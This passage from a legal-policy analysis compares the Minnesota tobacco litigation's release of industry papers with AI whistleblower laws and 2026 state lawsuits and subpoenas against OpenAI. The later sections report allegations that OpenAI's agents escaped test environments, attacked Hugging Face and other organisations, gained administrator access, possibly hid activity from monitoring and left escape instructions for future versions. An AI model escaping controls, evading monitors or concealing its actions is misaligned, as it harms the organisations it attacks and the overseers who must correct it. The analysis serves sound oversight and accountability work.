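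| Section 1102.5 | If they suspect a violation | If they suspect a violation | No | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes, normally after telling the employer | Yes | Only if self-employed | No |
| Illinois AI law, from 2027 | Yes, as under SB 53 | No, without safety duties | No | No |
| Connecticut AI law | Only if the escape could lead to another listed harm | No, without safety duties | No | No |
| EU directive | If they suspect a breach | If they suspect a breach | If they suspect a breach | Only in an emergency or after official inaction |
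| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Perhaps, if the company responded badly | If the company responded badly | Only if the developer hired them directly | No |

The researcher who goes to the attorney general is in the best position under California law, because evading control is one of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53. An escape alone is not enough, so the report should explain how the model could go on to cause mass casualties or enormous damage, for instance by attacking a power grid. It should also mention any public statement by the company that the finding contradicts, because section 1102.5 then applies as well. Under the federal bill, the same report might not be protected, because it went to a state attorney general. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state attorneys general to the list of recipients, which suggests they are not confident that the present wording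 includes those officials.

The engineer's protection depends mainly on whether the company has broken a law. If it has published a claim that its models cannot escape, the engineer can tell the manager that the claim is false and rely on section 1102.5. If the company has said nothing misleading and followed its own framework, California law may not protect a warning that New York law would.

An outside evaluator may understand the finding better than anyone else but has hardly any protection in the United States. A self-employed tester could use New York's law and would gain protection from the federal bill. Someone employed by an independent evaluation organisation usually could not, because the developer is not their employer. The developer might also retaliate by ending the organisation's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a developer gives access to a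 non-public system under a written agreement.

None of the American laws in the table protects a researcher who goes to a newspaper, even if the danger is immediate and the authorities have already ignored it. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. In a guide published the same month, Ganz and Koch, who helped write that proposal, advise against such protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

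### Trade secrets and misplaced confidence

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that AI companies had argued during the drafting that broad protection would encourage employees to reveal trade secrets. He agreed that covering too many people would increase the number who might "take advantage of this in an unfair way".

The Institute for Law & AI would address this concern by limiting who may receive the information. A law could cover every employee and contractor but protect only reports to a secure government office. Bullock and Arnold make a similar point about the federal bill, which protects warnings to officials and managers but not to the media or watchdog groups. This is a good answer to the fear that a rival will obtain the secrets, because covering more whistleblowers does not add recipients. It is less reassuring about security,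 because officials would hold more sensitive files that hackers could steal.

The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A covered employee who sends California's attorney general an internal report about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected from dismissal but lack this immunity. If the company sued over the document, the employee could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation under SB 53, but a judge might not agree.

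Critics of SB 53 make the opposite complaint, that its narrow protection misleads staff into thinking the law covers them. Early drafts also protected contractors and board members. According to the Public Press, amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, narrowed the wording. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was large enough for the law to protect reporting it.

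Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called it "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about unsafe practices that may be legal. The Public Press replies that federal aviation, car and railway laws have long protected such reports by contractors as well as employees. LawAI, which views the law more favourably, expects "covered employee" to include most people whose work relates to AI safety, and stresses that section 1102.5 still protects everyone else who reports a violation. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the law for its internal channel and notices about employees' rights.

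The complaint is fair for contractors, for employees without safety duties who want to report a danger that breaks no law, and for anyone thinking of calling a journalist. A product engineer who has read only that California now protects AI whistleblowers could easily make the serious mistake of disclosing something without legal protection. Kodama and Chen advise speaking to a lawyer before using even an internal channel, and say that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations.

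### What happens to a protected report

A protected report may never reach the public, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. According to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations, the attorney general's whistleblower hotline refers calls to the appropriate authority.

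LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, so it is unclear what the office would do. The office may also need help understanding a technical report. Ganz and Koch reported in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that it had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must report every year on the disclosures received from covered employees. The information will be anonymous and aggregated, so people may learn that employees have reported catastrophic dangers without learning which company or model they meant.

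A retaliation lawsuit could reveal more. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue for retaliation themselves, whereas the Illinois and New York AI laws rule out private lawsuits. The employee would have to tell the court what they had reported, and could use discovery to ask for the company's records. But many employment contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration, and SB 53, unlike the federal bill, has no clause against that.

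## How the Minnesota lawsuit opened the tobacco files

Legal discovery eventually exposed far more tobacco research than employees did, but only after decades of failure. Smokers began suing the cigarette companies in 1954. Walburn (1999) writes in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* that the companies handed over virtually no internal papers in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. Minnesota, which Walburn represented, sued in 1994 and obtained about 35 million pages in less than four years.

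### Why earlier lawsuits failed

The companies made discovery extremely expensive. They resisted even basic requests, so a smoker's lawyers needed a hearing and a court order to get anything. The companies also questioned dozens of minor witnesses around the country, often just before trial. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in a 1988 memo that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all its money. He thought this was especially hard on lawyers who worked alone. Protective orders kept those lawyers from sharing the cost.

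The first large disclosure came in the 1980s, when a judge in a New Jersey case, *Cipollone v. Liggett*, made the companies release thousands of confidential pages. The companies still withheld many others as privileged, and a related case shows how hard it was to challenge those claims.

Susan Haines was suing tobacco companies on behalf of the estate of Peter Rossi, who had smoked for 40 years. In 1988 she asked for documents about "special projects", research that the companies funded through their joint Council for Tobacco Research and that their lawyers largely administered. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc* (Aldisert, 1992), the companies handed over more than 2,000 documents and withheld about 1,500.

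A special master, someone a judge appoints to handle part of a case, concluded in 1991 that all but eight of the withheld documents were privileged. A magistrate judge, a federal judge who handles preliminary matters, decided that Haines had not shown enough evidence of fraud to remove the privilege. In February 1992 the trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, overruled the magistrate. His opinion, *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* (Sarokin, 1992), opened with an attack on businesses that choose "sales over safety, and money over morality". He also quoted from five of the disputed documents before the companies could appeal.

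That September the appeals court threw out Sarokin's order. He could overturn the magistrate only for a clear error, but he had relied on evidence from the *Cipollone* case that the magistrate had never seen. The court also gave the case to a new judge because Sarokin's opinion created an appearance of bias, according to the summary of *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc., et al.* in the legal database Tobacco Control Laws. Nobody then settled whether the papers were privileged. In 1993, after ten years of tobacco litigation, the law firm representing Haines asked to withdraw, citing the financial drain.

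### The companies' own indexes

Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued in August 1994 to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Many observers thought the plaintiffs needed few new documents, because Merrell Williams's papers had just become public. The companies offered to produce only what they had already disclosed in other cases.

Minnesota refused, and the companies produced far more documents than they had before. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and eventually gave Minnesota more than four million. Philip Morris had produced about 140,000 pages and gave Minnesota more than six million. BAT, which had never produced any documents, handed over several million pages.

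The companies' lawyers objected to nearly every request and said they did not understand terms such as "addictive", "smoking and health" and "document destruction policies". Minnesota therefore sought the indexes that the lawyers had been compiling since the 1980s to keep track of their clients' papers. Access to these indexes would make it much harder for the companies to leave documents out. R.J. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million on its index.

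The companies first said that they had no such indexes, and then that the indexes were protected work product. Courts almost never order the release of work product that contains a lawyer's opinions or strategy, but they may order the release of factual work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. In November 1995 Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick, who presided over the Minnesota case, ordered the companies to hand over only the factual parts of the indexes, such as each document's date, author, recipients and title. Because the indexes listed millions of documents, these details would not reveal the lawyers' strategy the way a list of a few key papers might have.

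To show hardship, Fitzpatrick worked out how long Minnesota would need to make its own index. The companies then expected to produce about nine million pages. He imagined five lawyers each working twelve hours a day, five days a week, and spending one minute on each page:

- Nine million minutes is 150,000 hours.
- Five lawyers working 60 hours a week put in 300 hours between them.
- They would need 500 weeks, or about nine and a half years. (The judge said nine.)

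The companies eventually produced about 35 million pages. Reading them at the same speed would have taken roughly 583,000 hours, or about 37 years for the five lawyers. To finish in two years, Minnesota would have needed 94 lawyers working twelve-hour days. Some of the material was worthless, and Walburn recalls thousands of pages about tobacco beetles.

The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, lost, and asked Fitzpatrick to reconsider. They handed over the indexes in June 1996, after a sixteen-month dispute. Minnesota's lawyers still read the documents a page at a time, but the indexes helped them decide what to look for and which privilege claims to challenge. The lawyers copied only one or two per cent of the documents the American companies had produced.

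### Papers held abroad

Philip Morris did some of its most important health research in Cologne, Germany, at a laboratory called INBIFO that belonged to a separate company in the group. A handwritten note from the files of Thomas Osdene, Philip Morris's former director of research, begins "Ship all documents to Cologne". According to the note, he would "act on" important letters sent to his home "and destroy" them. In his deposition, Osdene refused to answer questions about the note.

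Well into the case, Minnesota learned that Philip Morris was not producing all the relevant papers from its foreign affiliates. The company argued that it did not have to produce papers belonging to businesses Minnesota had not sued. But courts generally look at who controls a document. A company that can get a paper from an affiliate for its own business usually cannot claim that the paper is out of reach in a lawsuit. In March 1997, Fitzpatrick agreed with Minnesota and called the company's failure to search its affiliates' files "an egregious attempt to hide information".

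American Tobacco, which had by then merged into Brown & Williamson, disobeyed a similar order. Fitzpatrick fined the company $100,000 and stripped it of any privilege over 1,114 documents. It never fully complied, so he told the jurors they could assume the missing information was unfavourable. When the case settled, he added a penalty of $400,000. Losing the privilege probably hurt the company much more than the fines, which were trivial for a cigarette maker.

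### The arguments about privilege

The companies withheld about 230,000 documents as privileged. They had to list each one in a log, but the descriptions were often useless. R.J. Reynolds described more than 6,800 documents only with phrases such as "scientific research" or "smoking and health issues". Ciresi and colleagues calculated that about 40% of the company's privilege claims covered research into smoking and health.

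Minnesota argued that scientific facts are not legal advice. If a company chemist finds a carcinogen in smoke and asks a lawyer whether smokers could sue over it, the question and the lawyer's answer are privileged, but the laboratory result is not, because it is a fact about the cigarette that the chemist would have had without a lawyer.

Sending a document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Otherwise, a company could hide its whole archive by copying in its legal department. R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 2,500 reports by one scientist, Frank Colby, saying he had written them as a consultant to its lawyers. Minnesota's lawyers asked Colby under oath whether he had done the work for the whole company. He replied that it "was channeled through the lawyers".

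The companies also claimed that much of their research was protected as work product. But a manufacturer has a duty to study the dangers of what it sells, whether or not anyone is suing. Fitzpatrick accepted that safety research done under this duty was discoverable, even if it might also be useful in court.

These arguments did not apply to papers that contained legal advice. For those, Minnesota relied on the crime-fraud exception, which covers help with a present or future fraud but not advice about a past one. Under Minnesota law, the state needed preliminary evidence that a communication furthered a fraud and was closely related to it.

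Since 1954, the companies had told the public that they would support independent research into smoking and health. The alleged fraud was the difference between that promise and what they did with the results. Minnesota presented evidence that lawyers chose projects likely to help in court and arranged to keep riskier ones hidden. A proposal could become one of the council's special projects if its scientific director liked it; otherwise, the lawyers could pay for it separately, and the companies then claimed that the results were privileged.

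The companies replied that Minnesota had to prove every element of fraud, including that people had relied on the false statements. That would have been hard to do before trial, especially as the best evidence might be in the withheld papers. Fitzpatrick ruled on 9 May 1997 that Minnesota had made the preliminary showing. He objected to the companies using favourable health research in their publicity while claiming privilege for research "which may lead to the opposite conclusion".

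### Reviewing 230,000 documents by category

The companies wanted a judge or special master to examine every document. Fitzpatrick estimated that this would take one lawyer more than six years at five minutes per document. His estimate works out to about 150,000 documents. At the same rate, the eventual 230,000 would have taken more than nine and a half years.

He instead had the companies sort the documents into fourteen categories by subject. He used Minnesota's categories because the companies refused to suggest any. A special master, Mark Gehan, then took random samples and recommended a ruling for each category. Either side could choose more documents for him to review, and the companies could argue to him in private. After Gehan told the companies which documents he had sampled, they withdrew many of their privilege claims on those documents. He kept the documents in the sample because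 removing the weakest claims would have made the companies' other claims look stronger than they were.

He asked Minnesota to show that fraud was more likely than not, which was a higher standard than the law required. He first dealt with papers from Liggett, which had settled separately, then reported on the rest on 10 February 1998, three weeks after the trial began. He upheld the companies' claims in ten of the fourteen categories and recommended releasing the other four, which contained about 39,000 documents, or 17% of those withheld.

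Fitzpatrick agreed in March. The Minnesota courts refused to intervene, and on 6 April the US Supreme Court refused to delay the order. The companies then handed over the papers, about a month before the case was due to go to the jury.

### Which arguments did the work

The table gives the grounds for releasing each of the four categories, as reported in the Minnesota Court of Appeals opinion *State Ex Rel. Humphrey v. Philip Morris Inc* (Toussaint, 2000).

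| Category | Main grounds for release |
|---|---|
| Documents that other courts had ordered released, and others chosen for individual review | Not privileged, or closely related to the fraud |
| Scientific research and memos on smoking and health | Not privileged, factual work product that Minnesota needed, or fraud |
| Special projects | Fraud |
| The companies' public statements | Not privileged, or fraud |

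The ordinary limits of privilege would probably have been enough to open the scientific papers. The law professors Imwinkelried and McCall (1999) read Gehan's report this way in their paper *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*. They say he first found that the companies had not done the research mainly for a legal purpose, and they describe fraud as an alternative basis for his decision.

In some other states, too, judges had grounds other than fraud for releasing most of the documents they released. *A Survey Of Recent Developments In The Law* (Young, 1999) describes a Washington judge who reviewed a few dozen documents individually and ordered the full release of 27, only one of them solely because of fraud. In Kansas, a court found that 31 of 33 disputed documents contained no evidence relating to the fraud, but ordered most of the 31 released because they had too little connection with legal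 advice or a lawsuit. A Florida court, however, relied on the crime-fraud exception to release eight documents.

Fraud mattered more for the special projects, where lawyers had been closely involved. Minnesota's preliminary evidence of fraud also helped to justify reviewing the documents by category. Without a shortcut like this, the state could have gone to trial without the scientific reports, even if it was right about every one of them.

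Fitzpatrick also justified the release as punishment for the companies' abuse of the process. He held that a false claim over even one document tainted its category. This is the most questionable part of the ruling, because some of the 39,000 documents may have contained genuine legal advice, and no judge had read most of them. The companies argued that this denied them due process. The Court of Appeals disagreed in 2000, because the companies had sorted the documents themselves and had had many chances to defend their claims. But when the state's Supreme Court refused to intervene in 1998, it called individual review "an impossibility" without deciding whether the category method was proper. Another court might not accept that method, particularly if the company had behaved better.

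Imwinkelried and McCall think Gehan was right to release the tobacco research, but they fear that his reasoning could discourage other companies from studying the safety of their products. They would protect honest self-criticism with its own privilege, which a company would lose if it published a misleading selection of its findings.

The concern is reasonable, but the tobacco companies cut back their research while their claims of privilege still kept documents secret. In 1970 R.J. Reynolds closed the laboratory where it had been testing smoke on animals and dismissed 26 scientists, citing business reasons. Gehan found unrebutted evidence that the companies had agreed among themselves to limit research on smoking and health. A stronger privilege might not have changed this, since the companies also had to worry about regulators, customers and what a scientist might say in public.

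### Claude Teague's survey

Teague's 1953 survey for R.J. Reynolds, which linked heavy smoking to lung cancer, shows how long a paper could stay hidden during lawsuits. According to an account of the company's research that its outside lawyers later wrote, Teague was surprised by how much material "indicted" smoking. Teague said the legal department advised against circulating the survey. He believed that the general counsel, Henry Ramm, had advised the company to collect the copies and destroy them.

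Some copies of Teague's survey survived, and it came out through discovery in the Minnesota lawsuit. The lawyers' account of the advice to destroy it was among the papers released in April 1998, about 45 years after Teague wrote the survey. Minnesota had sued about 41 years after he wrote it, and smokers had been suing tobacco companies for nearly all of that time. The survey was seven years old when the Lartigue jury decided for R.J. Reynolds in 1960.

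Teague's survey reviewed published studies, so it mainly revealed what the company knew. The company's lawyers apparently thought this dangerous enough to justify destroying the evidence. If they had succeeded, discovery could not have recovered the survey.

In the mid-1960s, another scientist at the company, Jim Fredrickson, was identifying carcinogens called nitrosamines in smoke. His superiors told him to record the work in his laboratory notebooks and not to write a final report. A lawyer who asks for reports on carcinogens may miss a result like this, because it has no report title to list in an index.

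### How the papers stayed public

The case settled in May 1998, just before closing arguments. The companies agreed to pay Minnesota an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and the insurer $469 million over five. They also had to keep two depositories of the papers open, one in Minneapolis for the American companies and one in Guildford, England, for BAT.

The papers had been under a protective order since June 1995. The order let the parties mark any document confidential if they did so in good faith, but a confidential label created no presumption of secrecy, and the judge could change the order for good cause. The settlement lifted the restrictions on some papers and let Minnesota ask the court to release more. In November 1998 Judge Fitzpatrick opened the rest of the disputed papers and the indexes.

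The companies appealed. The Court of Appeals reasoned that a company has a fairly strong claim to continued protection if it hands over its secrets because a court has promised to protect them. But these companies had fought the orders up to the US Supreme Court and turned over the papers only after losing. The court added that the papers were important to public health and that the indexes would help the government and others search millions of documents. A committee of the House of Representatives had already put most of the 39,000 papers on the internet, so the argument no longer mattered for those.

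The companies also argued that releasing the papers took their property without compensation. The court declined to treat the fraud-related papers as ordinary business information, because that would mean ruling that "crime and/or fraud are part of the tobacco business".

Before the depositories opened to the public, every other state then suing the industry obtained the papers that Minnesota's lawyers had copied, known as the "Minnesota Select" set. In November 1998 the main companies reached a national settlement with 46 states. It required them to put their papers on public websites and maintain the sites until 2010, so researchers no longer had to travel to Minneapolis. The University of California, San Francisco, which already held the Williams papers, later built a searchable online archive of the whole industry's documents.

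The federal government sued in 1999 under the racketeering law, which was written for organised crime and also covers organisations that carry out repeated frauds. Minnesota's case had ended without a verdict, so its findings of fraud came only in rulings about access to documents. The federal case produced a full judgment in 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler found after a long trial that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. She also required them to keep posting documents from later lawsuits until 2021, by which time many of the papers were more than half a century old.

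### What the route needed

The plaintiff needed enough money to outlast the companies. In the *Cipollone* case, a jury awarded the smoker's husband $400,000 in 1988, but an appeals court later overturned the award. No law firm could justify reading millions of pages for that amount. Minnesota and its insurer claimed many years of medical costs for large numbers of people, which made the expense worthwhile.

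The plaintiff also needed a claim that a court would not dismiss early, because discovery normally ends when the case does. Individual smokers had to show that cigarettes caused their own illness and answer the argument that they had chosen to smoke. Minnesota relied heavily on consumer protection and antitrust laws. In 1996 the state's Supreme Court allowed the insurer to pursue such claims, although it dismissed another of the insurer's claims. The consumer protection claims also helped in the dispute over privilege, because they did not require proof that anyone had relied on the companies' statements. Gehan cited this when he rejected the companies' narrow definition of fraud.

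Fitzpatrick, the Minnesota judge, was willing to issue repeated orders and to punish companies that ignored them, but determination alone was not enough. Sarokin had been at least as hostile to the industry, and his order lasted seven months. Fitzpatrick also criticised the companies harshly, but he gave them repeated hearings and let Gehan apply a stricter standard of proof than required. The companies then waited until just before the trial to appeal against the category method, and the Court of Appeals ruled that they were too late.

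Finally, the papers could have gone back to the companies when the case ended. A plaintiff who wants to prevent this has to plan for it while the judge is drafting the protective order, before anyone knows what the documents contain. Later, the company can offer more money in return for silence, and an injured smoker with medical bills may have good reason to accept. Minnesota had more reason to insist on publication because it had an elected attorney general and a public health case to make.

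## Lawsuits and state investigations against AI developers

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company's agents escaped from their test environments. As in Minnesota, an elected attorney general is suing under consumer protection law and wants the company's internal records. California has already obtained and published one number that OpenAI had not made public, but it complains that it has received almost no internal documents.

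### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September 2026, served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI 47 days later. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

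California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described some incidents in general terms. If this account is right, the state had not received the internal memos, incident reviews or agent transcripts that would show what OpenAI's staff knew.

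No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. In these remarks, Pusateri did not dispute the figure of 80 or explain what OpenAI handed over.

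California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. This allegation makes OpenAI's internal knowledge relevant, so the state can use discovery to ask for staff warnings and incident reviews. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, adds that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its published safety policy. The state would need the monitoring records to test that claim.

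The financial stakes depend on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the total would be $5 billion. (Both ways of counting are only illustrations.) A company that feared the larger figure would have a strong reason to settle, and a settlement could end discovery before the state had seen much.

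### What the figures of 80 and 27 count

The state does not define a loss of control when it introduces the figure of 80, so subtracting 27 from 80 does not show that OpenAI concealed 53 dangerous incidents. The term could cover anything from one agent using a password it found online to hundreds of agents attacking a company. It may also be the state's own term, since Pusateri called the incidents "misalignment", meaning that an AI system behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

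The smaller figure is also slightly uncertain. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public incident log lists 28 events. The difference of one may only mean that OpenAI added an entry. The more important question is whether each log entry corresponds to one loss of control in the other count. If OpenAI grouped several related escapes into a single entry, it has disclosed more than the comparison suggests.

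A third figure counts the outside organisations that OpenAI notified of incidents. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 of them by 30 September. It notified an organisation if a model had bypassed the organisation's security controls, might have made its online service less available, or had otherwise harmed its website or service. One incident could therefore produce several notices, and an escape that never left OpenAI's network would produce none. The affected organisations may know about some of the incidents missing from the public log.

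The state now knows roughly how many incidents there were, but says OpenAI refused to give details of all of them. Those details could be serious, because Focal News lists a law enforcement agency, a federal agency, schools and small businesses among the unnamed victims in the complaint. The California Attorney General also alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

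### Why the state needed a subpoena

SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to notify the state. The July attack did too little damage to qualify, although the agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face. KQED reported that the attack also fell under the law's exclusion for certain safety evaluations.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations may be narrower than it sounds. It applies to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a state lawyer could argue that if agents hid their activity from OpenAI, the company should have reported it. The lawyer would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which might be difficult.

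The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may have nothing to report. California alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

A subpoena avoids both limits, because an attorney general can use it to request records of incidents that hurt nobody and raw logs in which the company overlooked something. But the attorney general first needs a reason to investigate. Bonta opened his investigation about two months after Hugging Face reported a break-in, and might never have opened it if the agents had attacked a company that didn't notice.

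If a company doesn't fully comply with a subpoena, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it, or can sue and seek the same records in discovery.

### What other states demanded after the attack

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, asking OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of records. These included material about earlier intrusions by its models, the discovery of the July attack, and any complaints or recommendations about safeguards during testing. The letter could not force OpenAI to hand anything over, but it made it much harder for the company to claim later that it had deleted records without expecting a lawsuit. The attorneys general warned of penalties for destroying evidence (*spoliation*) and demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against employees for protected whistleblowing.

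One of them, Steve Marshall of Alabama, opened his own investigation on 21 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* makes 16 requests and is a useful example of how much a state can demand before it sues. Among other things, Alabama wants:

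- all documents about the July attack and the testing that led to it;
- all documents about any other incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a computer, network or account;
- the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, with the related documents;
- all material about notes that agents apparently left for future versions of themselves, including instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls.

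The request about employees' concerns should cover the warnings about poor monitoring that two employees reportedly gave executives before the attack. But answering it would require OpenAI to list everyone who had complained. Someone who had quietly told one manager about a problem might not want the company's lawyers to have that list. A state could reduce this risk by asking for the complaints first and requesting names only when it needed a witness.

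Some of Alabama's instructions to OpenAI would have helped Minnesota in its lawsuit against the tobacco companies. OpenAI must produce documents under its control, wherever they are and whoever prepared them. For each document it withholds as privileged, it must give the date, author, recipients and subject, with enough detail for the state to judge the claim. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, and when, how and why.

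OpenAI could object that the requests are too broad. A demand for all documents about a test involving tens of thousands of agents could cover an enormous amount of material, and a judge might well narrow the request. A state would be better placed to negotiate if it had already decided which records it needed most.

### Investigations and lawsuits over ChatGPT

States were already investigating OpenAI's consumer business before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general sent a subpoena on 12 June on behalf of a coalition of states. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that the coalition includes 42 attorneys general, and ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* lists New York and Colorado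 among the states leading the investigation.

The coalition asked for documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and older people. It also asked about deep learning models and internal company policies. These requests could cover safety tests, depending on their exact wording, but they mainly concern how OpenAI treats its customers.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous. It relies heavily on advertisements, OpenAI's web pages and press reports, as plaintiffs often must before discovery. Florida also alleges that Altman personally chose which features to release, which gives the state a reason to ask for his messages about those decisions.

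People who say ChatGPT harmed them are also suing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes an anonymous woman's claim that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her. He allegedly sent the reports to her friends, family, colleagues and clients.

OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. A plaintiff harmed by the model could request the test records in discovery, but she would have to persuade the judge that they were relevant to her injury.

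Even before discovery, an individual's complaint can draw attention to a company's internal safety practices. In one stalking case, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI has an undisclosed automated flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons". She infers that such content must be widespread on ChatGPT, but a company could sensibly build a warning system for something very rare. Still, a lawyer who knows that the flag exists can ask how often it is triggered and what staff do next.

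These cases mostly concern OpenAI, and a case about ChatGPT users is unlikely to reach records of a prototype that no customer ever used. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports a broader lawsuit, filed on 12 November, in which online safety and consumer groups are trying to stop five leading AI companies from developing their models further. In principle, this lawsuit could force developers that have had no public scandal to disclose internal records. But advocacy groups often struggle to show that they have a right to sue over a risk that threatens everyone, so a judge might dismiss the case early. Duball also mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several developers, and an investigation would not face that difficulty.

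### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. The trial in spring 2026 made some of the founders' private writing public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read entries from his diary to the jury. The Florida Attorney General quotes one, "Making the money for us sounds great and all," which the state dates to as early as 2017.

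That entry took about nine years to become public. Florida then included it in a lawsuit less than a month after the first press report the lawsuit cites. Discovery by one plaintiff had helped another, which the tobacco companies' protective orders had been meant to prevent.

The diary entries, however, concern profit and reveal nothing about the safety of a model. Pretrial testimony was somewhat more relevant to safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The memo bears on whether directors could trust what Altman told them, including about safety, but it is not a test result or an incident report.

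This is partly because Musk's lawyers had to show what the founders had promised and when they changed their plans, so they had much more reason to request papers about money and control than test records. The table compares the cases in this way. Its last two columns are judgements based on each case's subject, not lists of what a court has ordered.

| Case or demand | Records it could best reach | What it would probably miss |
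|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | Incident reviews, agent logs, staff warnings | Other developers' incidents |
| Alabama's subpoena | The same, and the names of staff who raised concerns | Other developers' incidents |
| Multistate subpoena | Policies on advertising, health data and minors | Tests of unreleased models |
| Florida's lawsuit | What OpenAI and Altman knew about ChatGPT's risks | Tests of unreleased models |
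| Lawsuits by injured people | Tests and warnings for the model involved | Models that customers never used |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Founders' writing about money and control | Most test and incident records |
| Advocacy groups' lawsuit | Safety records of five companies | Everything, if dismissed early |

### Secrecy orders, settlements and arbitration

A developer in any of these cases will probably ask for a protective order, and its files will often contain genuine secrets and users' private conversations. The plaintiff must try to keep the order from covering safety findings that reveal neither. A judge could, for example, release the result of a hacking test but black out the commands the model used. A state can also ask at the start of the case for permission to share documents with other attorneys general.

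Lawyers can sometimes make a document public by filing it in court. California's court rules normally let a judge seal a record filed in support of a motion only after finding an interest that outweighs public access. The rule does not cover documents that the parties exchange in discovery and never file. If Bonta's lawyers want an incident report to become public, they therefore have a reason to attach it to a motion on an important question.

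Florida has a stronger rule, the Sunshine in Litigation Act, which forbids courts to conceal information about a *public hazard* and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The act covers only hazards that have caused injury and are likely to cause more. Florida could argue that ChatGPT meets this test, but the act would be much harder to apply to an unreleased model that had not yet hurt anybody.

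Private settlements are a familiar obstacle to making company documents public. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. The terms were confidential, and any confidential documents the families' lawyers had obtained are likely to stay private.

Arbitration can keep a case out of public court. OpenAI's terms of use send most disputes with American users to a private arbitrator, who usually allows less discovery than a judge would. A stalking victim who never used ChatGPT has not agreed to those terms, and neither has a state that sues in its own name. This is another reason state lawsuits are more promising than claims by individual users.

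### Safety research and lawyers

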